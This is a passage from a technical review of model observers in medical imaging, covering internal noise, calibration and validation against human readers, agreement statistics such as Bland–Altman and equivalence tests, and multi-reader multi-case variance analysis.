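$$d'_{\text{noisy}}=\frac{d'}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\left(\frac{d'_{\text{model}}}{d'_{\text{human}}}\right)^2-1}$$

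If a model has a d′ of 3.0 and people have 1.5, the ratio is 2 and α must be √3, or 1.73. The internal noise is then much larger than the noise from the images. *A practical approach* gives published values of α² from about 0.6 to about 10, which would divide d′ by 1.3 to 3.3. The larger values typically belong to nonprewhitening observers that have no model of the eye. A large α can therefore be a sign that the rest of the model omits something important about human vision.

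Some investigators leave internal noise out. Racine and colleagues ran their CHO without it on scans of a plastic model of the abdomen from 68 CT scanners. For a 5 mm sphere, the median AUC was 0.96 at the model's small size, 0.90 at medium and 0.83 at large. If readers had internal noise with an α of 1, the formula would reduce these figures to about 0.89, 0.82 and 0.75. If α were the same for every scanner, their order would not change, so leaving out internal noise does little harm when comparing scanners, but it matters when estimating how many lesions a radiologist would miss.

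### One match proves little

If a model starts out better than people, some value of α, the noise setting, will always make its d′ match theirs exactly in one condition, even if its channels are wrong. Testing the model therefore requires a second condition, with α unchanged.

Even then, the prediction depends on whether "unchanged" internal noise stays in proportion to the image noise in the decision variable or keeps a constant size. Suppose a Hotelling-type observer without internal noise has a d′ of 3.0 in condition A and 1.5 in condition B, and people reach 1.5 in condition A. With the usual template, the standard deviation of this observer's scores equals its d′, because the variance of the scores and the distance between the two class means both equal d′². Lowering d′ from 3.0 to 1.5 in condition A therefore requires internal noise with a standard deviation of 1.73 × 3.0 = 5.2. If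 that standard deviation stays at 5.2 in condition B, where the standard deviation of the scores is only 1.5, the internal noise is 3.5 times the image noise instead of 1.73 times.

| d′ | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without internal noise | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| With proportional internal noise | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| With constant internal noise | 1.5 | 0.42 |

Both versions fit condition A perfectly, but in a forced choice in condition B, one predicts that people will be right 70% of the time and the other predicts 62%.

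A designer can also add the noise earlier, to the output of each channel. In *Investigating the use of signal detection information in supervised learning-based image denoising*, each channel receives noise in proportion to its own variance. The template accounts for this noise by using (*K*ᵥ + *K*ᵢₙₜ)⁻¹ in place of *K*ᵥ⁻¹, where *K*ᵢₙₜ is the covariance of the internal noise. The noise then affects how the observer weights its channels as well as how often it makes mistakes.

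*Evaluation of internal noise methods for Hotelling observer models* (2007) found that the best method of adding internal noise depended on the model observer. People and three Hotelling-type models looked for simulated signals in real X-ray images of the heart's arteries, and had to say which of four images contained the signal. The CHO predicted human performance best with noise in its channels, while the other two models, one of which used Laguerre-Gauss channels, did so with noise in the decision variable. Internal noise therefore seems to compensate for whatever each model gets wrong, since the same method should suit every model if the noise were simply a property of people.

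### Other ways to imitate readers

**An eye filter.** The simplest alternative to channels is Burgess's combination of an eye filter and the nonprewhitening observer, described earlier. Most eye filters have the form

$$E(\rho)=\rho^{\,n}\exp(-c\,\rho^{\,a})$$

where ρ is now in cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field. In the version that *A practical approach* takes from Burgess, *n* is 1.3, *a* is 2, and *c* is about 0.04, which puts the peak at 4 cycles per degree. The filter removes very coarse noise, which would otherwise dominate the response in some kinds of X-ray image. It also reduces the extent to which detectability rises with the size of an object.

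This observer needs no covariance matrix, so it can work with far fewer images than a Hotelling observer. But its template cannot adapt to the background, and the investigator must choose the filter's shape, the viewing distance and the magnification. If the filter peaks at 4 cycles per degree and the viewing distance is 50 cm, the observer is most sensitive to patterns that repeat every 2.2 mm on the screen. Those patterns are the same size in the patient if the screen shows the body at life size, and a third of that size at threefold magnification.

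The choice of eye filter and viewing conditions can change d′ severalfold. Monnin, Racine and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of image quality and detectability in computed tomography*, sent the same CT images to seven laboratories and asked each to calculate d′. Without an eye filter, the results differed by up to 39%. When each laboratory chose its own eye filter and viewing conditions, the highest d′ was 6.45 times the lowest for the same images. All seven had chosen filters that agreed well with human performance in earlier CT studies, so good agreement in one study does not guarantee a correct d′ in another. The laboratories did agree to within 10% on how much d′ fell when the radiation dose was lower, so the model observer is still useful for comparing doses on one scanner.

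**Cues taken from readers' mistakes.** A CHO adds up its evidence into a single score. In *On anthropomorphic decision making in a model observer*, Avanaki, Espig and colleagues (2015) suspected that people scrolling through the slices of a breast scan decide differently. They examined lesions that readers had missed and concluded that a reader needs three cues at once: the lesion must be brighter than its surroundings, the same spot in the slice before, and the same spot in the slice after. Their model ranks the scans on each cue separately and gives each scan the lowest of its three ranks, so one weak cue is enough to make it miss a lesion. It also adds noise that increases with the complexity of the background. This design offers a plausible account of why readers miss lesions, but its designers must choose the cues, the rule for combining them, and how the noise grows. They note that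 their cues suit only a small lesion confined to one slice.

**Learning from human scores.** A designer can also skip the theory and train an algorithm on readers' responses. Jovan Brankov and his colleagues trained a support vector machine, a machine-learning method, to reproduce people's scores for a set of images. On images from different reconstruction software, it predicted people's scores better than a conventional CHO with the same training images. This approach can pick up human habits that nobody has identified. But because it is more flexible and learns from particular readers' opinions, it may also pick up peculiarities that other readers don't share.

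Deep convolutional neural networks learn many layers of their own filters and can combine the results nonlinearly. DeepAMO, a network by Eric Frey and colleagues, follows the steps a reader is thought to take when judging a three-dimensional scan. It outlines a possible defect, confirms it, and then produces a rating like the one a reader would give. It can take in several slices from several directions, which is closer to clinical reading than viewing a single slice with a lesion in a known place.

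A deep network is hard to fit to people because it may have millions of adjustable weights, while a CHO with fixed channels and one noise setting has a single quantity to fit. Setting the network's weights takes many human scores, although the point of a model observer is to avoid collecting them. With too few scores, the network can closely reproduce those it was trained on and still fail on new images. One way to reduce the need for scores is to train the network on the true answers and limit what it learns. Yu and colleagues did this in the MRI study described earlier by keeping signals out of the training images if people could not see them.

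### Calibration and validation

*Calibration* means using human results to set a model's adjustable parts: the noise level, the channels, the shape of the eye filter or the weights of a network. *Validation* means fixing all of these and then checking the model's predictions against human results that weren't used in calibration. When reports describe good agreement between models and people, it is often unclear whether they are describing calibration or validation.

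The breast study used the same six conditions, made from two scanning angles and three ways of filtering the data, to calibrate its model and to test it. The researchers chose the one noise level that brought the difference-of-Gaussians CHO closest to the participants across all six conditions, then reported a correlation of 0.95 between the model and the participants in those conditions. The agreement in overall level is calibration, because the researchers fitted it. The agreement in pattern is better evidence, since adjusting one noise level can change the pattern across six conditions only to a limited extent. The pattern was also not obvious, because both the participants and the model detected fewer spheres with a filter that blurs between slices, even though that filter gave the highest contrast-to-noise ratio at each scanning angle. Even so, predicting the result for a seventh condition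 would have been a stricter test.

Brankov argues that tuning the internal noise is a form of training, and that investigators should therefore test a CHO on data substantially different from the tuning data. In a comparison of ten established noise models and four sets of channels, he found that the best noise setting for some CHOs was very sensitive to the choice of training data.

A thesis under his supervision, *Channelized Hotelling Observer Optimization for Medical Image Quality Assessment* (Calvo González, 2011), applied the same test to eleven noise models. In one experiment, Calvo González tuned CHOs to human results on heart scans from one stage of an iterative reconstruction and tested them on scans from another stage. In a second, she tuned them on one background texture and tested them on a range of textures. The best CHO in each experiment predicted human results quite accurately,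 but the best noise model differed between the two. Four sets of channels and eleven noise models give 44 combinations, so one may fit well by luck. An investigator who picks the best combination by its test results has in effect used the test for calibration, and needs a third set of images to measure how accurately that combination predicts human results.

A model calibrated to a reader on simple backgrounds can still greatly overestimate that reader on complex ones, as the reader study behind the work of Avanaki and colleagues shows. The study compared two readers with a multi-slice CHO that had a simulation of human vision in front of it. On simple backgrounds, the model had an AUC of 0.97 and one reader had 0.926, so an α of 0.83 would bring the model down to that reader's level. On the most complex backgrounds, the model's AUC fell to 0.92 and the same α would lower it to 0.86, but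 the reader's AUC was 0.606. Constant noise would do little better, predicting about 0.83. The other reader scored 0.986 on the simple backgrounds, higher than the model, so no amount of added noise could have produced a match even there.

These figures are imprecise because the study had only two readers and 35 scans of each kind, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The revised model, with separate cues and extra noise on complex backgrounds, predicted the steep fall better. But the same reader study produced both the fall and the missed lesions that suggested the cues, so the model's success with those readers is calibration. Validating it would require new readers and backgrounds.

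## How closely have model observers matched human readers?

Investigators who report that a model observer agrees with human readers may mean any of four things. The model's accuracy may rise and fall with the readers' accuracy across conditions, which is correlation. It may equal theirs, which is absolute agreement. The model may rank scanners or software settings in the same order as the readers do. Or it may give the same answers to the same images, trial by trial. A model can meet some of these standards and fail others. If it always scores 20 points below the readers, it correlates perfectly with them and ranks every option as they do, but its estimates of how many lesions they will find will be badly wrong.

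### A CT experiment with one large miss

At the Mayo Clinic, Lifeng Yu, Leng and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of human observer performance*, calibrated a model in one condition and tested it in others. They filled a torso-shaped container with water and put in three rods, 3, 5 and 9 mm wide, to represent lesions. The rods were 15 Hounsfield units darker than the water, a small difference on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000. They scanned the container 100 times at each of five radiation doses, then removed the rods and scanned it again to get signal-absent images of the same places.

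From these scans they made 21 forced-choice tests of 100 trials each. Fifteen covered every combination of rod and dose with conventional reconstruction, and six used a newer, iterative method. Four medical physicists took all the tests, which gave 8,400 human answers.

The model was a CHO with 60 Gabor channels, covering six frequency bands, five directions and two phases. The researchers added internal noise and adjusted its strength until the model matched the readers in one condition (α = 9.35 on the study's own scale). They kept that setting for the remaining conditions, which therefore tested whether the match held beyond the condition used for fitting, although most of them differed from it only in dose or rod size.

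The correlation between model and readers was 0.986 for the conventional method and 0.985 for the iterative one. But for the smallest rod at 120 mAs, the second-lowest dose, the two disagreed about what the new method did:

| Smallest rod, 120 mAs | Conventional | Iterative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 79.8% | 68.8% | −11.0 points |
| Model | 78.3% | 77.4% | −0.9 points |

The readers' d′ fell from about 1.18 to 0.69. If d′² is proportional to dose, as it is when independent images are averaged, this drop is equivalent to cutting the dose to about a third. A hospital with only the model's results would have concluded that the new method made almost no difference.

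Part of the fall may be chance. Its standard error would be about 3 points if all 400 answers in each condition were independent, but it could be as high as 6 points because the four readers judged the same 100 pairs. Even so, the model's prediction for the new method was 8.6 points too high for a small lesion at a low dose, the kind of case where the choice of software matters most.

The correlations could not show this miss clearly. Yu, Leng and colleagues calculated one for each reconstruction method, so neither measures whether the model predicts the difference between methods. If the model had overrated every iterative image by 10 points, both correlations would have been the same.

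A better check on absolute agreement is a Bland–Altman plot, named after the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman. For each condition, the investigator subtracts the readers' accuracy from the model's and plots the result against the average of the two. If the differences have mean *d̄* and standard deviation *s*, the *limits of agreement* are

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s$$

If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them should fall between these limits. The mean difference shows whether the model generally performs better or worse than human readers, and the width of the limits shows how far off it may be in a single condition.

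The Mayo researchers made such plots and reported a mean absolute difference between the model and the readers of 1.0 percentage point for the conventional method and 2.1 for the iterative one. The iterative average describes none of its six conditions well, because the model differed from the readers by 8.6 points for the smallest rod at 120 mAs and was typically within a point of them in the other five.

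### Why correlations run high

A correlation coefficient compares the model's errors with the spread of the readers' scores, so an investigator can raise it by including very easy and very hard conditions. Suppose the readers' accuracies have a standard deviation *S* across conditions, and the model's accuracy in each condition is the readers' accuracy plus an error with standard deviation *e*, unrelated to difficulty. Then

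$$r=\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+e^2}}$$

The table shows what happens when a model with errors of 3 percentage points meets sets of conditions with different ranges.

| Readers' accuracies spread evenly over | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 points (from guessing to perfect) | 0.98 |
| 20 points | 0.89 |
| 10 points | 0.69 |
| 5 points | 0.43 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. Even with a correlation of 0.98, it would be a poor guide for choosing between two similar protocols. If readers do 4 points better with one protocol than with the other, independent errors of 3 points would cause the model to score the worse one higher about 17% of the time.

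The Mayo tests covered an eightfold range of dose and a threefold range of rod width. Any sensible measure will rate a wide rod at a high dose as easier to see than a narrow one at a low dose, and these easy predictions raise the correlation considerably.

Rank correlations have the same weakness. *Correlation between model observer and human observer performance* compared three readers with a CHO with Gabor channels at detecting faint lesions at unknown locations in CT images. The rank correlation across four dose levels was 1.0 for both 3 mm and 5 mm lesions, whether or not the observers also had to locate the lesion. But the correct order of the doses was known in advance, because a higher dose gives a less noisy image. A perfect rank correlation is impressive only if the options are hard to rank, as two reconstruction methods at the same dose may be.

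A high correlation can also fail to show which of two models is better. Radiologists page through a stack of slices, while most model observers judge a single slice. *Correlation between a 2D channelized Hotelling observer and human observers* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this difference matters. The study, also from the Mayo group, used a container of 18 faint spheres, five doses covering a sixteenfold range, and both conventional and iterative reconstruction. Three medical physicists took 16 forced-choice tests of 100 trials twice, once with single slices and once paging through the stack.

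| Readers viewed | Model used | Correlation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single slices | Single-slice CHO | 0.972 (0.919 to 0.990) |
| Stack of slices | Multislice CHO | 0.952 (0.865 to 0.984) |
| Stack of slices | Single-slice CHO | 0.957 (0.879 to 0.985) |

The single-slice model tracked readers of the stack about as well as the model designed for stacks, which is convenient for laboratories because the simpler model is easier to run. One of the three readers, however, was significantly more accurate with the stack, while the other two showed no significant difference. A single-slice model cannot predict such a gain, but the gain hardly affects the correlation as long as it is similar from one test to the next.

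### Testing several metrics on the same readers

*Correlation between human detection accuracy and observer model-based image quality metrics* (Solomon and Samei, 2016) compared eight image quality metrics with the same human results. Eleven readers, far more than in most such studies, took forced-choice tests on CT images of faint targets in three sizes and five contrasts. The images came from conventional reconstruction and an iterative method called ADMIRE. Solomon's 2016 dissertation, *Advanced Techniques for Image Quality Assessment of Modern X-ray Computed Tomography Systems*, uses the same images and reports that readers did as well with ADMIRE at 56% less dose as with the conventional method. A useful metric therefore had to reflect this difference between the methods as well as the obvious effects of size and contrast.

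The simplest metric was the contrast-to-noise ratio, which divides the target's contrast by the standard deviation of the noise. A second version also accounts for the target's area. The other six metrics were four nonprewhitening observers, with and without an eye filter and with and without internal noise, and two channelized Hotelling observers, with and without internal noise.

Besides correlation, Solomon and Samei used the *linear discriminator error*, which tests whether a metric is biased toward one of the two reconstruction methods. On a graph of human accuracy against the metric, each condition is one point. If the metric is unbiased, a given value corresponds to the same human accuracy for both methods, so the two sets of points overlap, and a straight line drawn to separate them puts close to half the points on the wrong side. If the metric is too high for one method, that method's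 points shift sideways, and a line can separate the two sets with fewer mistakes. A good metric therefore has an error near 0.5.

| Metric | Correlation with readers | Discriminator error (0.5 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| The same, weighted by area | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Nonprewhitening | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| … with eye filter | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| … with internal noise | 0.86 | 0.30 |
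| … with both | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| CHO | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| CHO with internal noise | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The plain contrast-to-noise ratio correlated poorly with human readers (0.36) because it doesn't account for target size. Including area raised the correlation to 0.83, only slightly below those of the model observers. A high correlation here mostly reflects how easy it is to see large, high-contrast targets in low noise, and capturing that doesn't require a model of an observer.

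The metrics differ much more in the second column. The area-weighted ratio had the lowest error, 0.15, meaning that a line dividing the points by the ratio's value and the readers' accuracy identified the reconstruction method correctly for 85% of them. Equal values of the ratio therefore did not mean equal human performance. The nonprewhitening observers had only slightly higher errors, although their correlations matched those of the CHO. With the CHO, the line identified the method little better than guessing. The CHO is therefore a better choice for comparing the two reconstruction methods, even though an investigator choosing by correlation would pick the nonprewhitening observer with an eye filter and internal noise.

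The CHO's drawback was imprecision. Its confidence intervals were more than eight times as wide as those of any metric outside the CHO family, probably because it has to estimate a covariance matrix from a limited number of images. It could therefore need many more scans to detect a small difference between protocols, even if it was not biased toward either one.

### A margin fixed in advance

None of the statistics so far includes a threshold for how closely a model must match human readers. Investigators sometimes test whether the model and the readers differ significantly and, if not, declare them equivalent. Small studies are more likely to reach that conclusion, because with few readers and few images even a large difference may not be significant.

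An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the data, the investigator names an equivalence margin Δ, the largest difference between machine and human that is acceptable. If θ₀ is the readers' proportion correct and θ₁ the model's, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: |\theta_0-\theta_1| \ge \Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: |\theta_0-\theta_1| < \Delta$$

The investigator starts by assuming that the difference is too large, and rejects this assumption only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ. A small study has a wide interval, so it will usually fail to show equivalence.

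In the MRI study described earlier, Yu and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used such a test with a margin of 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Their model observer, a neural network with eight convolutional layers, had to tell lines from pairs of dots. They first trained it on images from full scans, then adapted it to each method of making images from less data.

**Choosing the training images.** The researchers selected the network's training images by testing a human reader, a trained non-physician. The reader judged 50 pairs of conventionally processed images for each combination of signal length, brightness and amount of scan data. Only combinations that the reader got right every time went into the training set. The network therefore did not learn from human mistakes, but its training excluded the signals that this reader found difficult.

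The selection depended on one reader and a fairly short test. A reader whose true accuracy is 94% still has about a 5% chance of scoring 50 out of 50, so the true accuracy for some of the combinations with perfect scores may have been slightly below 100%. The reader also saw only conventional images, so the training set reflects the signals a person can see in those images, which may not be visible to a person after AI processing.

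**Sizing the study.** In a pilot with three other tests of the statistics in mind (there would be four comparisons in all), three readers got 93% right and an early version of the network got 88%. A gap of about 5 points leaves only 5 points before the margin. To show equivalence with a correction for four comparisons, the standard error had to be below about

$$\frac{0.1-0.053}{2.5}=0.019$$

The researchers calculated that four readers judging 160 different pairs each, or 640 in all, would be enough. The readers saw every pair in four forms, made from either about a fifth or about a sixteenth of the usual scan data and processed either conventionally or by an AI network called a U-Net.

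| Scan data and processing | Readers | Model | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth, conventional | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.043 (−0.008 to 0.095) |
| A fifth, U-Net | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.029 (−0.008 to 0.066) |
| A sixteenth, conventional | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.065 (0.034 to 0.095) |
| A sixteenth, U-Net | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.003 (−0.019 to 0.024) |

All four intervals lie inside the margin, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the model was statistically similar to the readers. Two of the intervals come very close to the margin's limit. If the published intervals do not already include the planned correction for four comparisons, applying it would extend these two to about 0.109 and 0.104, just outside the margin.

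A model can also be equivalent to the readers within a margin and still differ reliably from them. In the third row, the whole interval lies above zero, so the model was reliably better than the readers, by an amount that the researchers had agreed to tolerate. Near the top of the accuracy scale, that amount can be a large difference in d′. An accuracy of 0.89 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, and 0.95 to about 2.3, which is a third higher.

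The study's results for shorter and longer signals give eight differences in all between the model and human readers, enough to estimate rough Bland–Altman limits. The differences have a mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of about 0.030, so the limits run from about −0.02 to 0.09. The model did slightly better than readers on average, and in a new condition of the same kind it might score anywhere from 0.02 below them to 0.09 above.

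### When the model passes but misses the comparison

Yu and colleagues built their observer to compare processing methods, and the reader study directly tests how well it does so. With a fifth of the data, U-Net processing improved the readers' performance by about 4 points and the observer's by about 3. With a sixteenth of the data, it improved the readers' performance by 7 points but the observer's by only 1.

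The gap was widest for signals of 5 and 6 mm. Readers went from 83% correct with conventional images to 93% with U-Net images, while the model went from 91% to 94%. The model had little room to improve because it already did so well on the conventional images.

This weakens one of the study's main findings, that with a sixteenth of the data, the U-Net improved PSNR and SSIM without generally improving performance on the task. That finding was based on the model observer, but the four human readers did perform better with the U-Net images on signals from 5 to 8 mm. The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance, because the model's lead over the readers was 0.062 smaller on the U-Net images than on the conventional ones, a difference of more than three standard errors if the two leads are treated as independent.

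The study's most worrying figures compare the U-Net with a full scan. For 4 mm signals, the model observer's AUC fell by 25% with a fifth of the data, as already mentioned, and by about 40% with a sixteenth. For 5 mm signals, it fell by about 5% and 10%. The validation study included neither 4 mm signals nor full scans, so nobody has checked these comparisons against several readers. The model overrated human performance on conventional images from partial scans. If it also does so on those from full scans, it will exaggerate how much people lose with the U-Net. In one example, the U-Net turned a single line into a false pair of dots, which shows that some loss is real, but not how large it is for a human reader.

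The margin of 0.1 was too wide to prevent this problem. Yu and colleagues called it relatively relaxed and justified it by the large differences between individual readers in published studies. They also said they wanted a model that showed the same trends as readers, and did not aim to prove two processing methods equivalent. A margin for comparing methods would depend on the smallest difference between them that matters. If each of two predictions may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, the predicted accuracies must differ by more than 0.2 before their order is certain. Here, the readers' accuracy differed between methods by 0.04 and 0.07. The researchers could instead have set a margin for the *change* in accuracy from one method to the other, and tested whether the model and readers agreed on that change.

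### The same answers to the same images

Two observers with the same accuracy may still make different mistakes. Suppose a reader and a model each get 80 of 100 trials right. They agree on all 100 trials if they fail on the same 20, but on only 60 if they never fail on the same trial. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 68, because both are right on about 64 trials and both are wrong on about 4.

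The FDA study couldn't measure trial-by-trial agreement, because the readers judged 640 pairs and the researchers estimated the model's accuracy from a separate set of 4,000. This was reasonable for their purpose, since the larger set made the estimate very precise. In the 2013 Mayo study, the model and the readers judged the same 2,100 pairs, so a trial-by-trial comparison was possible, but the main results compare the percentages of correct answers.

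Readers don't agree perfectly with themselves, so a model shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with them. Suppose half the variance in a reader's responses is internal noise, which is different each time. If this reader is right 80% of the time and takes the same forced-choice test twice, the two sets of answers will match on only about 77% of trials. A model that agreed with the reader on 75% of trials would be doing nearly as well as the reader's own second attempt. Reports of trial-by-trial agreement should therefore include both the agreement expected from accuracy alone (68% here) and the reader's agreement with themselves.

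### What each use requires

An engineer choosing between two reconstruction methods needs the model to rank them as readers would. The model can outperform readers by 10 points, provided the gap is similar for both methods. The validation must include the kinds of images that the engineer wants to compare. High correlations within each method, such as those in the 2013 study, are not enough to show that the model ranks the methods correctly, because they can miss discrepancies like the one for the smallest rod at 120 mAs.

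Deciding how far to cut a dose is more demanding, because the size of the difference matters as well as its direction. In a later part of his dissertation, Solomon inserted artificial liver lesions into scans of 21 patients and compared conventional reconstruction with another iterative method, SAFIRE. A nonprewhitening observer's d′ was 65% higher with SAFIRE. If d′² is proportional to dose, the dose could be cut by about 63% with no loss of detectability. In a forced-choice experiment with people, the possible reduction was 22%. The conversion from d′ to dose is rough, but the gap is wide. The observer correctly showed that the software helped, but a radiology department that set its doses by the observer's figure would probably cut them much too far.

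Predicting how many lesions radiologists will miss requires absolute agreement, with narrow limits and with readers and images like those in the clinic. Trial-by-trial agreement is necessary only if the model must replace a reader on individual images, for example to identify the lesions that people are likely to overlook. Most studies of image quality do not need it because they report only averages.

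Published studies often provide less evidence of agreement than their use requires. Ott, Ba and colleagues (2016), in *Patient exposure optimisation through task-based assessment*, tested a channelized Hotelling observer against three medical physicists in 32 conditions. They reported strong agreement, but based this on comparing graphs, without an agreement statistic. In the eight conditions with the largest and highest-contrast target, both the model and the readers scored 100%. At the two higher doses, scores for the other targets were also at or near 100%. About 20 of the 32 conditions were therefore so easy that any competent observer would have matched the readers.

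Another problem with the scores was that the researchers trained and tested the model on the same images, which tends to make a model look better than it is. They had too few images for separate sets, and they acknowledged the problem but cited a standard textbook to defend the practice. They also noted that the model sometimes did better than people at low contrast and low dose, the conditions in which a decision to reduce the dose would depend on the model. They still concluded that the experiment had established the model's reliability for assessing image quality.

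A recent study of liver CT gives even less evidence that its observer matches human readers. In *Optimization of hypovascular liver lesion detectability in dual-energy CT*, Gulizia, Dromain and colleagues (2026) tested whether new scanning and reconstruction methods would let doctors inject patients with less iodine, a contrast agent that makes tumours easier to see but can harm the kidneys. They scanned a plastic abdomen in three sizes and calculated d′ with a nonprewhitening observer that had an eye filter. From this they estimated that the iodine dose could fall by at least 31.3%. Their only evidence that the observer predicts human performance is one sentence that mentions a preliminary step with two human observers and a "very good correlation". They give no coefficient, number of images or range of conditions.

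The study's use of d′ also requires absolute agreement with human readers, not just correlation. Its iodine estimate depends on the size of a difference in d′, and it treats a d′ above 1.9 as a sign of excellent lesion visibility. Yet the value of d′ depends heavily on the choice of eye filter, as the seven-laboratory comparison showed. The liver images also came from deep-learning reconstruction, and modern reconstruction methods can invalidate the spatial-frequency shortcut that the observer used, according to *Nonprewhitening model observers in the Fourier and spatial domain*.

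The estimate would be too high even if the observer were perfect. Gulizia and colleagues assumed that iodine could be cut by the same percentage that d′ rose. But d′ in their formula is proportional to contrast, and contrast is proportional to iodine. If d′ rises by 31.3%, iodine can be divided by 1.313 before d′ returns to its old value, and this cuts the iodine by only about 24%. They do describe their figure as theoretical and say that clinical studies should confirm it.

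## How much do readers, cases and laboratories vary?

Gulizia and colleagues checked their observer against two people. Even a perfect match would not show how well the observer predicts other readers, because both people might be unusually good or unusually poor at the task. The images are also a sample, and another batch from the same scanner might be harder. To address both problems, a *multi-reader multi-case* (MRMC) study has several readers judge many cases (each case is one patient or one image) and estimates how much the result might change with new readers and new cases.

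### Readers, cases and their interaction

Suppose *r* readers each judge the same *c* cases, and let *Ā* be the average of their AUCs. Its variance has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A)=\frac{\sigma_R^2}{r}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{c}+\frac{\sigma_{RC}^2}{rc}$$

The first variance component, σ_R², comes from differences in readers' skill. It is the variance of the AUCs that different readers would reach if each judged an endless supply of cases. The second comes from which cases happen to be chosen. Adding readers doesn't reduce it, because a hard set of cases lowers everyone's score. The third comes from the interaction between readers and cases. For example, one reader may miss small lesions and another may miss those near the edge of an organ. This component also includes each reader's inconsistency over time, which investigators can separate from the interaction only by having readers judge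 the same cases twice.

Adding cases doesn't reduce the error that comes from differences between readers. If readers' AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.04, a study with four readers has a standard error of at least 0.04/√4 = 0.02. The investigator must also estimate the 0.04 from the same four people, which widens the 95% confidence interval to about ±0.064. If the four average 0.85, the average for all such readers could plausibly be from 0.79 to 0.91. With an equivalence margin of 0.1, a model could pass only if its AUC were within about 0.036 of the four readers' average.

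*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives figures for the other two parts, taken from a real study. Five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in MRI scans of 114 patients. Each reader's AUC had an error variance of 0.00080, which came from the choice of cases and the reader's own inconsistency, and the errors of any two readers had a correlation of 0.43. About 0.00034 of the variance was therefore common to all the readers, and the other 0.00046 was specific to each reader. The table combines these figures with an assumed standard deviation of 0.04 between readers.

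| Readers | Cases | Standard error of average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 114 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 1,140 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 114 | 0.022 |
| 16 | 1,140 | 0.012 |

In a study with four readers, collecting ten times as many cases improves precision only a little, and quadrupling the number of readers has about the same effect. A precise result requires more readers and more cases.

Treating the readers' errors as independent makes a study look more precise than it is. With five readers and a correlation of 0.43, the variance from the cases is 1 + 4 × 0.43 = 2.7 times the value calculated by assuming independence. In *Comparison of the low‐contrast detectability of two ultrasound systems*, six people took forced-choice tests, and an analysis that ignored the correlation between them substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

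### What a comparison cancels

The aortic study compared two ways of presenting MRI scans, and each radiologist read every case both ways. A radiologist who is better than the others is probably better with both, so this advantage cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Readers still vary in how much their scores change between the two presentations. The average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, a difference of 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.088.

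Hillis and Schartz used these results to plan a larger study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With five readers, the study would need 213 cases for its conclusion to apply to new readers and new cases, but only 126 for it to apply just to those five readers. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would be too few for a conclusion about readers in general, because three people give such a poor estimate of how much readers differ.

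Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. If a study has fewer, they advise investigators to treat the readers as fixed and limit the conclusion to those individuals. They complain that published studies often do not state which kind of conclusion they support. Many of the validation studies described so far had three or four readers.

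When an investigator compares a model's AUC with the readers' average, differences in skill among the readers don't cancel, because the model takes their place. The minimum standard error of 0.02 for four readers therefore applies in full. Some of the error from the choice of cases does cancel if the model judges the same cases as the readers. Testing whether the model and the readers improve by the same amount when the software changes also removes differences in general skill, so the change in accuracy is a more precise basis for validation, provided readers respond to the new software in similar ways.

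### Three methods of analysis

Most MRMC studies use one of three methods, named after the researchers who developed them. All three estimate the same kinds of variation but start from different quantities.

**Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz** turns each reader's AUC into a set of numbers, one per case. The program leaves out one case, recalculates the AUC, and uses the change to work out how much that case contributed. If *A* is the AUC from all *c* cases and *A*₍₋ₖ₎ is the AUC without case *k*, the contribution, or *pseudovalue*, is

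$$Y_k = cA-(c-1)A_{(-k)}$$

An ordinary analysis of variance then divides the variation in these pseudovalues among readers, cases, imaging methods and their combinations.

**Obuchowski–Rockette** analyzes the AUCs directly, modeling each as the sum of an overall average, the effects of the imaging method and the reader, and an error. The errors are correlated because the readers judge the same cases. The method estimates this correlation separately for the same reader with different imaging methods, different readers with the same method, and different readers with different methods. Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz is a special case of this approach, which also works with other ways of estimating the correlations.

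**Gallas's** method defines AUC as the proportion of pairs of one signal-present and one signal-absent case in which the signal-present case gets the higher score. Two of these comparisons are related if they share a reader, a signal-present case or a signal-absent case, and the method derives the variance by counting how often each kind of sharing occurs. It does not assume that separate effects add up. *Probabilistic foundations of the MRMC method* (2005) says it was standard practice at the time to assume that the effects add up and are uncorrelated.

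Gallas's method also treats diseased and healthy cases separately, so an investigator can predict the precision of a study with a different ratio of the two. Hillis and Schartz, by contrast, assumed the pilot study's ratio of 45 diseased patients to 69 healthy ones when they calculated their figure of 213 cases. The R package *iMRMC*, which is based on Gallas's method, can also analyse studies in which some readers did not judge every case.

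Treating readers as a sample often matters more than which method is used. For the average AUC, simple formulas convert the variance components of one method into those of another, according to *5.3 Components of Variance*, part of a software manual from the FDA's Division of Imaging, Diagnostics and Software Reliability (DIDSR). Researchers who test whether AI helps doctors still use the two older methods. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz, and *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used Obuchowski–Rockette.

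### Thirteen laboratories, one set of images

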